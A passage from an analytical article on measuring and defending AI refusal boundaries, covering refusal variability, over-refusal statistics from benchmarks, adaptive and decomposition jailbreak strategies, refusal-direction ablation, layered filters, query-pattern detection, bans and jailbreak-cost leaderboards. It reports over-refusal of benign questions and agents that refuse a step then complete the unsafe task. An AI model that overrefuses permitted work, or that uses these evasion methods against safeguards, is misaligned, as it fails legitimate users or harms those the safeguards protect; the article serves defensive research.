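The larger problem is that a majority label hides occasional harmful answers, and an attacker needs only one. If a model answers a harmful request 5% of the time, three runs will nearly always give the correct majority label, "refuse", but a tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

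Larsen also estimated how quickly an attacker could exploit these exceptions. Across his four models, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request produced at least one full answer in 20 runs. For half of these, the expected number of tries before a full answer was two or fewer. But the calculation leaves out most requests with a much lower chance of success, because they would usually have produced no full answer in 20 runs.

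### Twenty-five versions of each refused request

Heverin tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with about 65 requests for malicious computer material. He calls them prompt injections, though they are direct requests, not instructions hidden in other text. Both models had refused every request in its original form. Heverin then sent 25 reworded versions of each, for 3,274 runs in all, and classified the responses by hand. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the versions and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%.

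The kind of material requested made more difference than the style of rewording. The table gives the share of versions that received a partial or full answer.

| Material requested | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text connected with ransomware, which locks files for money | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Code for keyloggers, which record what someone types | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| Other or mixed | 4.4% | 5.1% |
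| Malware code | 0% | 0% |

Heverin found that the pattern held in an analysis that allowed for versions of the same request being related, but he doesn't report how many requests each category contained. Since 4 and 6 answers out of 25 would give exactly 16.0% and 24.0%, the ransomware category could be as small as one request. The zeros for malware code are hard to interpret for the same reason. Some rewordings also asked for something milder than the original, and a model may be right to answer those.

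The failures were concentrated in a minority of requests. With GPT-4o, 28% of requests failed at least once in 25 versions, but about two thirds would have done so if every request had shared the model's average failure rate of 4.4% per version. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding figures are 32% and 74%. At least half of the requests had an entropy of zero, because the model refused every version.

Heverin also pools all of each model's responses and reports an entropy of 0.293 bits for GPT-4o and 0.346 bits for GPT-4.1. These figures depend only on the overall shares of the three outcomes, so they don't describe any neighbourhood and would be the same if every request were equally unstable.

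Most of the difference between the two models came from partial compliance, in which a model declines a request but still includes useful information about it. GPT-4.1 did this in 1.7% of runs and GPT-4o in 1.0%, while their rates of full compliance were almost equal, at 3.6% and 3.4%. A yes-or-no test that counted partial answers as refusals would have found practically no difference. The gap is only about a dozen responses, but the treatment of partial answers also matters in Larsen's larger data set, where the average flip rate of 24.9% falls to 17.8% if they count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals.

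### Repeated refusals in 2026 models

Larsen's models are small, and OpenAI has long since replaced the two that Heverin tested. Jordan (2026) tested newer models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. In August 2026, he sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models. When a model refused a harmless or merely controversial prompt, he sent the same prompt four more times. Two other models classified each response, and Jordan discarded the classifications that did not match.

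On these repeats, Claude Opus 5 gave a mixture of refusals and answers to 10.1% of the prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 15.0%. The figures depend heavily on how the tester treats disputed responses, which are often borderline. When Jordan counted a response as a refusal only if both judges did, the shares for all six models rose to between 21.8% and 34.5%. He warns against using the results to rank models.

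Four repeats also often miss variation in a model's refusals. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, four more tries have only a 34% chance of producing a mixture of refusals and answers. Because Jordan repeated only prompts from outside the harmful sets, his results don't show how consistently these models refuse dangerous requests.

Some refusals come from an input classifier rather than the model. Across the full set of prompts, a classifier blocked 794 requests to Opus 5, and the model refused another 790. GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 such blocks and Claude Haiku 4.5 had none. When a service puts a classifier in front of the model, repeated attempts measure the combined boundary of the two. A developer who wants to correct an error has to know which one caused it. Jordan's repeat test covers only refusals that the models wrote.

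Partial answers are still common. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models questions about protein design, five times each. On the most sensitive questions, nine of the 18 leading models tended to help but add warnings or leave things out.

### Whether models can predict their own refusals

Measuring how refusal changes around a request would take much less work if a model could predict what it would refuse. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested this on four models with 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, graded from 1 (clearly safe) to 5 (clearly harmful), with two paraphrases of each. The 50 requests at level 5 came from AdvBench, a public collection. The model first predicted whether it would refuse, then received the request in a new conversation that didn't include the prediction.

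The models' predictions of whether they would refuse were correct 95.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. Llama predicted far more refusals than it made.

Sonnet 4 correctly predicted whether it would refuse 91.0% of the time at level 3, which Gondil had labelled borderline, and 79.3% of the time at level 4, "likely harmful". Its overall score implies only about five errors in the 450 predictions at the other three levels. Gondil attributes the dip at level 4 to the actual refusal rates, which were 0.3% at level 3 and 57% at level 4. The model answered almost all of the requests labelled borderline, so they were far from its actual refusal boundary. At level 4 it often predicted a refusal and then answered.

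Accuracy also fell to between 56% and 79% for requests that a model refused in some wordings but not in others, compared with 94% or more for requests it always or nearly always refused. Gondil acknowledges that variable behaviour is harder to predict. If a model refuses one of three versions of a request, a single prediction for all three can be right at most 67% of the time.

Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that refusal changes sharply from one request to the next. His design can't support this conclusion, because with one response to each of three wordings, the measured rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

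In some cases, asking models for their confidence helped show which predictions were reliable. Sonnet 4.5 was right 98.3% of the time when it gave the highest confidence, which it did for 85% of its predictions. GPT-5.2, however, made 80% of its errors at the highest confidence. A developer could use such predictions to choose which requests to test most heavily, but they can't replace the tests.

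### The cost of a stricter boundary

Once a tester has found harmful requests that a model sometimes answers, the obvious remedy is to train it to refuse more often. The danger is over-refusal, in which the model also refuses harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. A simple formula shows how this happens. Suppose each request has a danger score x, the policy is to refuse everything above zero, and the model refuses with probability

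1 / (1 + e^(−(x − c)/w))

where c is the score at which the model refuses half the time and w sets how gradually its behaviour changes.

| Model | Harmful request (x = 1) | Harmless request (x = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training (c = 0, w = 1) | 73% refused | 27% refused |
| Boundary moved (c = −2, w = 1) | 95% refused | 73% refused |
| Boundary sharpened (c = 0, w = 1/3) | 95% refused | 5% refused |

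Moving the boundary and sharpening it have the same effect on the harmful request but opposite effects on the harmless one, so a test of only harmful requests can't show which change occurred. Real requests don't lie on a single scale, but López-Ávila and colleagues observed something close to both changes.

The researchers wanted Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. To produce training examples, they instructed the model to refuse harmful political prompts and kept the responses that a classifier confirmed as refusals. After training on these responses, the model refused 84.75% of such prompts, up from 9.47%. The effect extended well beyond politics, with unsafe responses on three general sets of harmful requests falling from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the model also went from refusing 2% to refusing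 74% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that contain alarming words or topics.

López-Ávila and colleagues then tried training on both sides of the boundary. They added about 5,000 harmless prompts, written to match the harmful ones in subject but not in purpose. The training penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour on these harmless prompts. They measured the result on 1,539 new pairs.

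| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 91.88% | 32.94% |
| Refusals and harmless counterparts | 87.72% | 4.16% |

The model made about 443 fewer false refusals but failed to refuse 64 more harmful prompts. That trade-off is worthwhile for political questions but might not be for weapons, because the share of harmful prompts that the model didn't refuse rose by half, from 8% to 12%. The experiment covers one topic and mainly one model, so the size of the trade-off elsewhere is unknown.

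The wording of the training examples also affects refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares examples that open with a stock refusal to examples that only explain the problem with the request. Models trained on explanations alone were more willing to answer harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Varying the refusal among 15 phrasings also made models more willing to answer these questions, but not as much as leaving it out.

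Commercial models have the same drawback. RefusalBench has 47 sets of three questions that describe the same kind of protein-design task but with different targets. The benign version uses a harmless human protein, the borderline version uses a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from an organism under the tightest controls.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
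|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% refused | 91.5% refused | 100% refused |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% refused | 96.2% refused | 100% refused |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% refused | 54.0% refused | 81.7% refused |

By majority verdict, Opus 4.7 refused 23 questions that Opus 4.6 had answered, and 21 of them were benign. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the stricter boundary did not improve detection of dangerous requests. Their test had little room to show an improvement, since Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use question. It also used only plain requests, so it can't show whether the change made jailbreaks harder. Refusing every dual-use question isn't clearly correct either, because these questions describe legitimate research. All three models refused every time on a separate set of 15 requests with an openly harmful aim. Weidener and colleagues also think that the Claude refusals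 reflect Anthropic's whole service, including any filters, and not necessarily the models alone.

The measured over-refusal rate depends on which harmless prompts the tester chooses. Opus 5 refused 0.4% of XSTest in Jordan's data but 15.7% of FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to be harder to distinguish from harmful ones. A developer could report either figure as the model's over-refusal rate.

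### Outside the neighbourhood

A local map can show which refusals depend on wording, and a developer can retest those requests after every update. Developers can't easily predict how long a map will stay valid. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave the same majority verdict on all 141 RefusalBench questions, but the next version gave a different verdict on 23 of them.

The map also covers only the wordings someone tried. If 1% of the versions of a request would get an answer, a random sample of 25 has a 78% chance of including none of them. A person or program that writes variants in a few familiar styles may miss them no matter how many it writes. Testing every text is impossible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 texts of 20 tokens.

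A tester also can't assume that the refusal patterns measured around neighbouring requests will fit together, as they would for a linear spam filter. In Heverin's data, most requests had no failures among 25 versions, while the rest failed about one time in six on average. Measurements around a stable request would not have revealed the unstable ones.

Most of these maps also cover only the model's first response, but many real tasks continue after a refusal. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools over many steps, measures how often a model refuses a dangerous step but later carries out the unsafe task. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 did this in at most 10% of the cases they had initially refused, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did it in 47%. A test that ended at the first refusal would have recorded these cases as safe.

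## Attackers who learn from each answer and defenders who count attempts

An attacker can use a refusal to choose the next attempt. Hughes and Biroli measured success curves for attacks that did not use earlier responses, and such curves can badly understate what an adaptive attacker will achieve.

Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a success probability p of 0.001, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise p by 2% of its current value. Without learning, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 18%. With learning it is 93%, because p has grown to about 5% by then. The attacker has a 50% chance of having succeeded after about 136 attempts, instead of 693. A tester who estimated p from the early attempts would see almost no difference between an attacker who learns and one who doesn't. Real learning is less steady, and an attacker may learn very little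 from a long run of identical refusals.

But most responses contain more information than that. A partial answer shows which parts of a request the model will help with. A refusal in the model's own words suggests the request reached the model, while a standard error notice suggests a filter stopped it. Jordan could count the two separately for Claude Opus 5, so an attacker could too. A provider can hide the difference by sending the same notice in every case, but then honest users can't tell what went wrong either.

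Attackers can learn from yes-or-no feedback alone. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. An attacker with a fixed approach succeeded 47.2% of the time, and one who learned from whether the service allowed or blocked each request succeeded 99.4% of the time. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks defeated defences that had looked strong on fixed tests. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that an attacker could get past filters deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI knowing only whether each query was flagged. The attacks took 660,000 to 800,000 queries and drew many flags, on accounts exempt from bans.

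The more an attacker has to probe, the more of those flags the provider can act on. If only a tenth of 660,000 queries were flagged, and the provider closed each account after 20 flags, the attacker would lose 3,300 accounts.

### Training a model to refuse in several ways

The most direct defence is to lower p. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to do this by changing how refusal works inside the model. A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. In many models, researchers can find a pattern across these numbers, called a direction, that largely controls refusal. When Coalson and Hong removed this direction from four models, the models gave harmful answers to 60% to 92% of harmful requests. Six kinds of jailbreak weakened the same direction, by up to 83%. They call this kind of refusal "fail-open" because a single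 failure is enough to let harmful answers through.

Their remedy is to train the model for up to ten rounds. In each round, they search for a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests with that direction and all the earlier ones blocked, so it has to develop another way of refusing. On harmless requests, they block nothing and penalise the model for departing from its original behaviour.

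The result was tested against Best-of-N, which makes random surface changes to a request. The table gives the share of requests on which the attack succeeded. DeepRefusal is a rival defence that trains a model to keep refusing when one direction is missing.

| Model | Training | 1,200 attempts | 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 91.4% | 98% |
| Llama 2 7B | Fail-closed | 8.4% | 14% |
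| Llama 2 7B | DeepRefusal | 11.7% | 24% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 73.9% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fail-closed | 7.5% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B | DeepRefusal | 1.3% | 8% |

A fall from 98% to 14% is large, but the test was narrow. It covered two small models and one kind of attack, run at its default settings and not tailored to the new training, and an automated judge scored the responses. Hughes's team did far better against the defended model Cygnet after tailoring the same attack to it, so an attacker who adapts might succeed more than 14% of the time. Every result at 7,200 attempts is a multiple of 2%, which would fit a set of only 50 requests. If so, the two defences differ by only two requests on Gemma.

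The training also hasn't removed the benefit of making more attempts. On Llama 2, the success rate rose by two thirds between 1,200 and 7,200 attempts. A request that failed all 7,200 times could still have about a 1 in 2,400 chance of succeeding on each attempt.

The wider tests used five models and the six kinds of jailbreak. Three of the six jailbreaks build their prompts against the model under attack, so they adapted to the defended versions. The jailbreaks' average success rate was 1.6% against models with fail-closed training and 2.1% against those with the next-best defense, a difference that could be due to chance.

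Fail-closed training makes models refuse more harmless requests, and the size of the increase depends on the model. Llama 2 answered 72% of a sample of harmless but alarming-sounding questions before the training and 46% after it. For Gemma 2 2B, the share fell only from 98% to 88%, while DeepRefusal cut it to 34%. A developer might reasonably prefer the fail-closed version of Gemma to the DeepRefusal version, even though the repeated attack succeeded slightly more often against it.

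### When layers fail together

Coalson and Hong also trained a version of Llama 3 8B in which they blocked only the newest direction in each round. It too developed several directions that could each cause a refusal, but they weren't independent. Removing all ten directions found during training raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 97%, while removing the fail-closed version's ten directions raised the rate only to 1%.

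The same problem affects separate safeguards, such as a model's refusal training and an output filter. The chance that both fail on one attempt is

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(filter fails, given that the model has failed)

If the two are independent, the last term equals the filter's ordinary failure rate, and a developer can multiply the two rates. Three independent layers that each fail 1% of the time fail together once in a million attempts. If the same 1% of attempts defeats all three, they fail together once in a hundred attempts, so the second and third layers add no protection.

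Real layers are probably somewhere in between. Suppose 1% of the wordings an attacker tries are unusual, and both the model and the filter handle them badly.

| Wordings | Model gives a harmful answer | Filter misses a harmful answer | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (99%) | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Unusual (1%) | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| All | 1.0% | 10.8% | 0.5% |

A developer who tested each layer separately and multiplied the averages would expect a harmful answer to get through in 0.11% of attempts. The true rate is nearly five times higher, even though the two layers are independent for any given kind of wording. An adaptive attacker, who notices that unusual wordings work and then uses only those, succeeds in 45% of attempts.

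To avoid this mistake, the developer can collect harmful answers that the model gave under attack and measure how many of them the filter misses. The developer can also choose layers that depend on different evidence. For example, a system that counts an account's past flags doesn't depend on how the current request is worded.

### What temperature zero changes

A provider could also remove chance from the output by using greedy decoding and routines that prevent rounding differences. How much this helps depends on what causes the harmful answers.

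Two models can each answer a harmful request in 1% of attempts at temperature 1 but behave differently at temperature zero. In the first model, every wording has a 1% chance of getting an answer, and the first token determines whether the model answers or refuses. The more likely first token begins a refusal, so this model never answers at temperature zero. The second model always answers 1% of wordings and never answers the rest, so an attacker who tries new wordings still succeeds in 1% of attempts at temperature zero.

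Real models have both kinds of failure, which would explain why setting the temperature to zero barely hindered Hughes's text attack on some models but hindered it much more on others.

Fixed outputs also hurt the defender because an attacker comparing wordings no longer has to repeat each one to average out the noise, so the provider has fewer attempts to notice.

A developer who tests the first model at temperature zero but releases it at temperature 1 will also miss all of its harmful answers.

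### Spotting a sequence of queries

An attacker whose attempts each succeed with probability p = 0.001 fails 999 times on average before the first success. If the provider notices enough of these failures before then, it doesn't need to recognise the successful attempt, which by definition gets past the safeguards.

The simplest measure is a rate limit, which caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. At 100 requests a day, an attacker would need a week to make 693 attempts. Limits meant mainly to manage the load on a service are much looser. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) cites Google's image recognition service, which then allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute, enough to make 10,000 attempts in less than six minutes.

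Chen and colleagues tried to detect attackers from the pattern of their queries. An attack such as Brendel's Boundary Attack moves towards its target image in small steps, so it sends thousands of nearly identical pictures. The detector converts each picture into 256 numbers, so that similar-looking pictures get similar numbers, and stores the results for each user. When a new picture arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar ones in that user's history. If their average distance from the new picture is below a threshold, the service closes the account and clears its history. The attacker then has to open another account, so Chen and colleagues measured the defence's strength by how many accounts an attacker would lose.

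The Boundary Attack needed about 14,700 queries to produce one altered image and set off the detector 288 times. That is once every 51 queries, the highest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier pictures before it can react. The researchers then tried to beat their own system by disguising each picture before sending it. With simple changes of brightness or contrast, the attacker still lost hundreds of accounts. The best disguise, produced by a neural network trained for the purpose, let the attack succeed on 76% of images, with 97 accounts lost per success. With the same disguise, the attacker lost only 12 accounts per success against a cruder detector that compared pictures pixel by pixel.

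An attacker who wants to avoid losing any accounts has to wait for old queries to drop out of the history. If the service keeps them for 100 hours, an attack that would set off the detector 97 times takes more than a year. Chen and colleagues estimated that storing the histories would cost at most 14 cents per user per month.

Closing an account also tells the attacker that the last query was too similar to earlier ones. A service can make it harder to tell which query caused the closure by closing accounts only at set points, for example when the number of queries reaches the next power of two. But the attacker can keep querying until the next point, so a direct attack might need only half as many accounts. More closely spaced points would reduce the number of accounts the best attack needs only from 97 to about 88, but each closure could reveal more.

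A later paper, *Blacklight* (2020), proposes a competing detector and reports that Chen's system catches only a small share of an attack's queries because it resets after each detection. A persistent attacker with several accounts can outlast it. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Blacklight cut the success of leading attacks to as low as 0%. But *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that detectors that compare single queries can mistake similar harmless queries for an attack, and that newer attacks adjust their steps to stay just outside the detection threshold.

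A detector that reacts only to very close matches raises fewer false alarms but leaves more room for adaptive probing. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) addresses this trade-off by also checking how the classifier's probabilities change over a series of queries. It reports a false alarm rate of 6%, compared with 42% for other leading detectors, though even 6% would be far too high for automatic bans.

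Similarity detectors also can't detect an attack prepared offline against a substitute model. Chen and colleagues suggest combining theirs with a training method designed to resist such attacks. In their test, this cut the success rate of one prepared attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%.

### Following an account from one conversation to the next

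Similarity is a less useful signal for a chatbot, because many honest users send nearly identical requests, for example when they revise a letter or run the same instructions on thousands of documents. But a chatbot's provider can also look for requests that are suspicious on their own, such as a request for a weapon. The image service could judge only the pattern of queries, because a picture of a cat is innocent in itself. The chatbot's provider can count how often the model or a filter has refused an account's requests, across all its conversations.

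Counting refusals can miss an attack made up of requests that each look harmless. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 harmful multiple-choice questions about biology. When they asked GPT-5 directly, it answered only 1.3% correctly, mostly because it refused. When they split the questions into smaller ones and used a weaker model to combine the replies, they got 50.6% right. They propose a monitor that considers a user's past queries and responses and blocks the user once there is enough evidence of misuse. The monitor has to link conversations from the same person, so it relies on a stable account, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may rotate accounts.

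### The race between a success and a ban

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each failed attempt the provider bans the account with probability b. On any attempt, the attacker either succeeds, with probability p, or fails and loses the account, with probability (1 − p)b. Otherwise the race continues as before. The chance that the success comes first is therefore

S = p / (p + (1 − p)b)

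For p = 0.001 and b = 0.05, S is 0.001 / 0.05095, or about 2%. Without bans, an attacker with a single account would eventually succeed, so bans greatly reduce that attacker's chances. With k accounts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − S)^k, or about 63% for 50 accounts.

| p | Chance of a ban after each failure | One account | 50 accounts | Accounts needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
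| 0.001 | 5% | 2.0% | 63% | 35 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 1.0% | 39% | 70 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 347 |
| 0.0001 | 5% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 347 |

At a 5% ban rate, an account lasts about 20 attempts, so 50 accounts allow roughly 1,000. When the chance of success per attempt (p) is much smaller than the chance of a ban (b), an account's chance of succeeding before it is banned (S) is close to p divided by b. Making the model ten times harder to break therefore lowers S about as much as banning accounts ten times faster. Doing both would cut the chance of success with 50 accounts to about 1%.

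The calculation assumes that p stays constant, but a banned attacker keeps what they have learned. An attacker who raises p by a fiftieth with each failure, as in the earlier example, reaches even odds after about seven accounts instead of 35. A provider can make that knowledge outdated by retraining its filters on the jailbreaks it discovers. The hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) does this every 24 hours.

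Bans do little to slow an attacker who can open a new account in a minute. The developer in that example also checks users' identities, and it counts each ban as lost time. Its red teamers keep their accounts during the main test, but each time one would have been banned, the developer adds the time needed to get a new account to that person's total. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks. If each account took five hours, an attacker would need 175 hours to get the 35 accounts in the first row of the table.

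Sun and colleagues found that even when a monitor can't link an attacker's accounts, it can still work against someone who makes one fixed series of requests, provided that honest users mostly return under accounts the service recognises. The provider can then be stricter with new accounts. If many honest users also arrive through new accounts, stricter treatment blocks them too. Sun and colleagues also proved that when attackers can retry and learn from each block, the attackers' success rate approaches 100% for any low limit on how many honest requests the service may block.

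The proof assumes that the attacker can always open new accounts. In practice, each one may require a phone number, a payment card or an identity document, and the attack ends when the attacker runs out of these. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend linking identities reliably or imposing a cost for each new one.

### False bans and shared accounts

Misuse is rare, so even an accurate monitor may ban more honest users than attackers. Suppose 100 of a service's million accounts belong to attackers. A monitor that catches 95% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 95 attackers and about 1,000 honest users. For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors by how much misuse they catch at a fixed rate of false alarms. It allows false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations. If each honest user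 in this example had one conversation, up to about 100,000 of them would be flagged.

A false alarm rate that is low per query can also be high per account. Chen's detector had a false alarm rate of 0.1% per query. If false alarms were independent, a user who sent 1,000 unrelated pictures would have a 63% chance of losing the account. The true chance should be lower for someone with a short history, because a new picture has fewer stored ones to resemble, but Chen and colleagues accept that a real service may need a stricter setting.

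Banning at random after a flag, as in the race, is a poor rule for honest users. Someone who sends 1,000 requests a year, of which 1% are wrongly flagged, has a 39% chance of a ban if each flag carries a 5% risk. A rule that bans an account after ten flags in 100 requests would almost never ban this person. An attacker whose every attempt draws a flag would lose the account after ten attempts, compared with an average of 20 under the random rule. But an attacker can mix in harmless requests to keep the share of flags down, so the provider also has to watch totals over longer periods.

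False flags are also unlikely to be spread evenly across users, and a scientist who works with dangerous proteins may draw them constantly. If a filter wrongly flags 10% of the scientist's requests, the ten-in-100 rule has a 55% chance of banning the scientist within the first 100 requests. Claude Opus 4.7 refused most of the benign questions in RefusalBench, so a provider that counted every refusal as a sign of misuse could soon ban the researchers who ask such questions. Clymer's hypothetical developer first suspends the account, then warns the user, and bans only if the suspicious requests continue. A person reviews the most serious cases before the developer reports anyone to the authorities.

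Shared accounts make counting harder. A company may send the requests of thousands of customers through a single account. One attacker could get the whole company banned, or the customers' occasional false flags could add up to what looks like an attack. Sun and colleagues point out that a monitor may miss an attack if it treats one attacker's requests as the work of several people, and may block unrelated people for something none of them did if it combines their requests. A provider can ask the company to give each customer a separate label, but then it has to trust the company's labels.

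### Models that run where nobody counts

Defenders cannot count attempts on a downloaded open-weight model, because the attacker can run it without an account, a rate limit or a filter. At one response per second, 10,000 attempts take less than three hours.

The owner of a copy can also interfere with the model's internals, so safeguards inside the model have to withstand more than prompts. Fail-closed training protects against some of this interference. When a refusal direction was removed from Llama 3 8B, the model gave harmful answers to about 92% of requests before the training and 8.5% after it, averaged over two ways of finding the direction. But the trained model still gave harmful answers to more than 83% of requests when the attacker controlled the opening words of its response, which anyone running the model on their own computer can do. The owner can also retrain the copy to stop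 refusing.

Open-weight models can also weaken the defences of closed services. An attacker can practise on a downloaded model, where failures have no consequences, and send a closed service only the attempts that worked. Some will fail there because the models differ. But if practice raises p on the closed service from 0.001 to 0.05, a single account's chance of success before a ban in the race above rises from 2% to about 51%.

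## How testers state the strength of a safeguard today

Rate limits, bans and identity checks increase the effort an attack takes, but a success rate doesn't show by how much. An attack that works on 5% of requests may have taken the tester an afternoon or a month. Testers have therefore begun to report the effort behind a success, in attempts, hours of expert work or money, but they haven't settled on one unit. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research institute GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

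Some organisations still use percentages. MLCommons, an industry group that builds benchmarks, reports a "Resilience Gap", which is the share of acceptable responses to ordinary test prompts minus the share when testers add well-known jailbreaks. A model that falls from 99% to 89% has a wider gap than one that falls from 60% to 55%, although the first model gives a higher share of acceptable responses in both conditions.

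A percentage also depends on how hard the tester tried. When Cisco attacked 15 closed models with single messages, it succeeded at similar rates on Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%). When it spread attacks over several messages, the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%. Three Amazon models resisted the longer attacks better than the single messages, so no standard correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

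### Counting attempts and hours

The simplest remedy is to state the number of attempts next to the success rate. In January 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute did this for agent hijacking, which uses prompt injection to make an AI agent do something harmful. On average, its attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% with 25. As with jailbreaks, the extra attempts helped less than they would have if every task had been equally easy.

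The security company Gray Swan now publishes similar scores for newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the company's results from December 2026. Within 15 attacks, hidden instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

If attempts are independent, testers can use the success rate after 15 attacks to calculate an upper limit for a longer series of the same attacks. A rate of 2.3% after 15 attempts becomes about 14% after 100 if all cases are equally hard, and less if they aren't. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts could exceed that limit.

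Expert hours are a better unit for attacks that people develop by hand, usually to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one.

That is a roughly fortyfold increase, and differences in skill probably explain little of it, since the same institute did both tests. But the time would vary for other attackers. A novice might take weeks or give up, while an expert who had just broken a similar model might need much less than seven hours. The figure also excludes any computer time the experts used, and better attack software would reduce it even if the safeguard stayed the same.

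### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, published a leaderboard that ranks models by what it costs to find a universal jailbreak. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the tests in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. The software assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500 using the same techniques. The team tried the attacks on four leading models in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

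Each domain had 72 harmful requests. Half asked for specific technical information and half stated a harmful aim openly. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, and dropped it from any domain where it succeeded on fewer than four. The team then tried the remaining attacks on another 24 requests, and ran those that succeeded on at least half of them on the full set. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it then succeeded on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests (75%).

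| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Each attack is counted once, even if it is universal in three domains. Because the random set was twice as large as the expert's, the raw counts understate the value of expertise. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Someone with this expert's knowledge would typically need only one or two attacks to break either model, so the prices in the last column apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's software but does not know which techniques work.

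The expert mostly achieved higher success rates on the same weak points that the random search found. Across the ten combinations of domain and model for Grok and Gemini, the two searches' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer could therefore use a cheap random search to find which domains need work, though the correlation covers only the two models whose safeguards failed.

FAR.AI also sent each of its 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak. The judge counted none of Claude Fable 5's answers as harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave harmful answers to one request, and Grok 4.5 did to 15. Ten plain repetitions thus rarely drew harmful answers from these models, although repetition had worked well on Llama 2.

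### Two calculations, two prices

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is an average. Timm and colleagues divided their spending on random attacks by the 63 universal jailbreaks they found, which implies a total of about $3,700. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and may be able to stop before spending that much. But if many of the 63 are small variations on one idea, jailbreaks are harder to find than a count of 63 would imply, because the attacker has to find that idea first.

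The team therefore made a second estimate. Its imagined attacker takes attacks in random order, tries each on eight requests, and tests the ones that succeed on at least half more thoroughly, up to a total of 103 requests. The attacker stops at the first attack that passes. The cost is roughly

price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried before one passes

and the calculation raises the last number when the successful attacks resemble one another.

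Suppose an attempt costs two cents, one attack in ten passes the short test, and one in 50 is universal. The attacker makes 8 attempts with every attack and another 95 with each that passes, an average of 17.5 attempts per attack. Testing 50 attacks takes 875 attempts and costs $17.50. Without the short test, it would take 5,150 attempts and cost $103.

The next table gives the second estimate by domain and the share of requests without a jailbreak that each service blocked before the model wrote anything.

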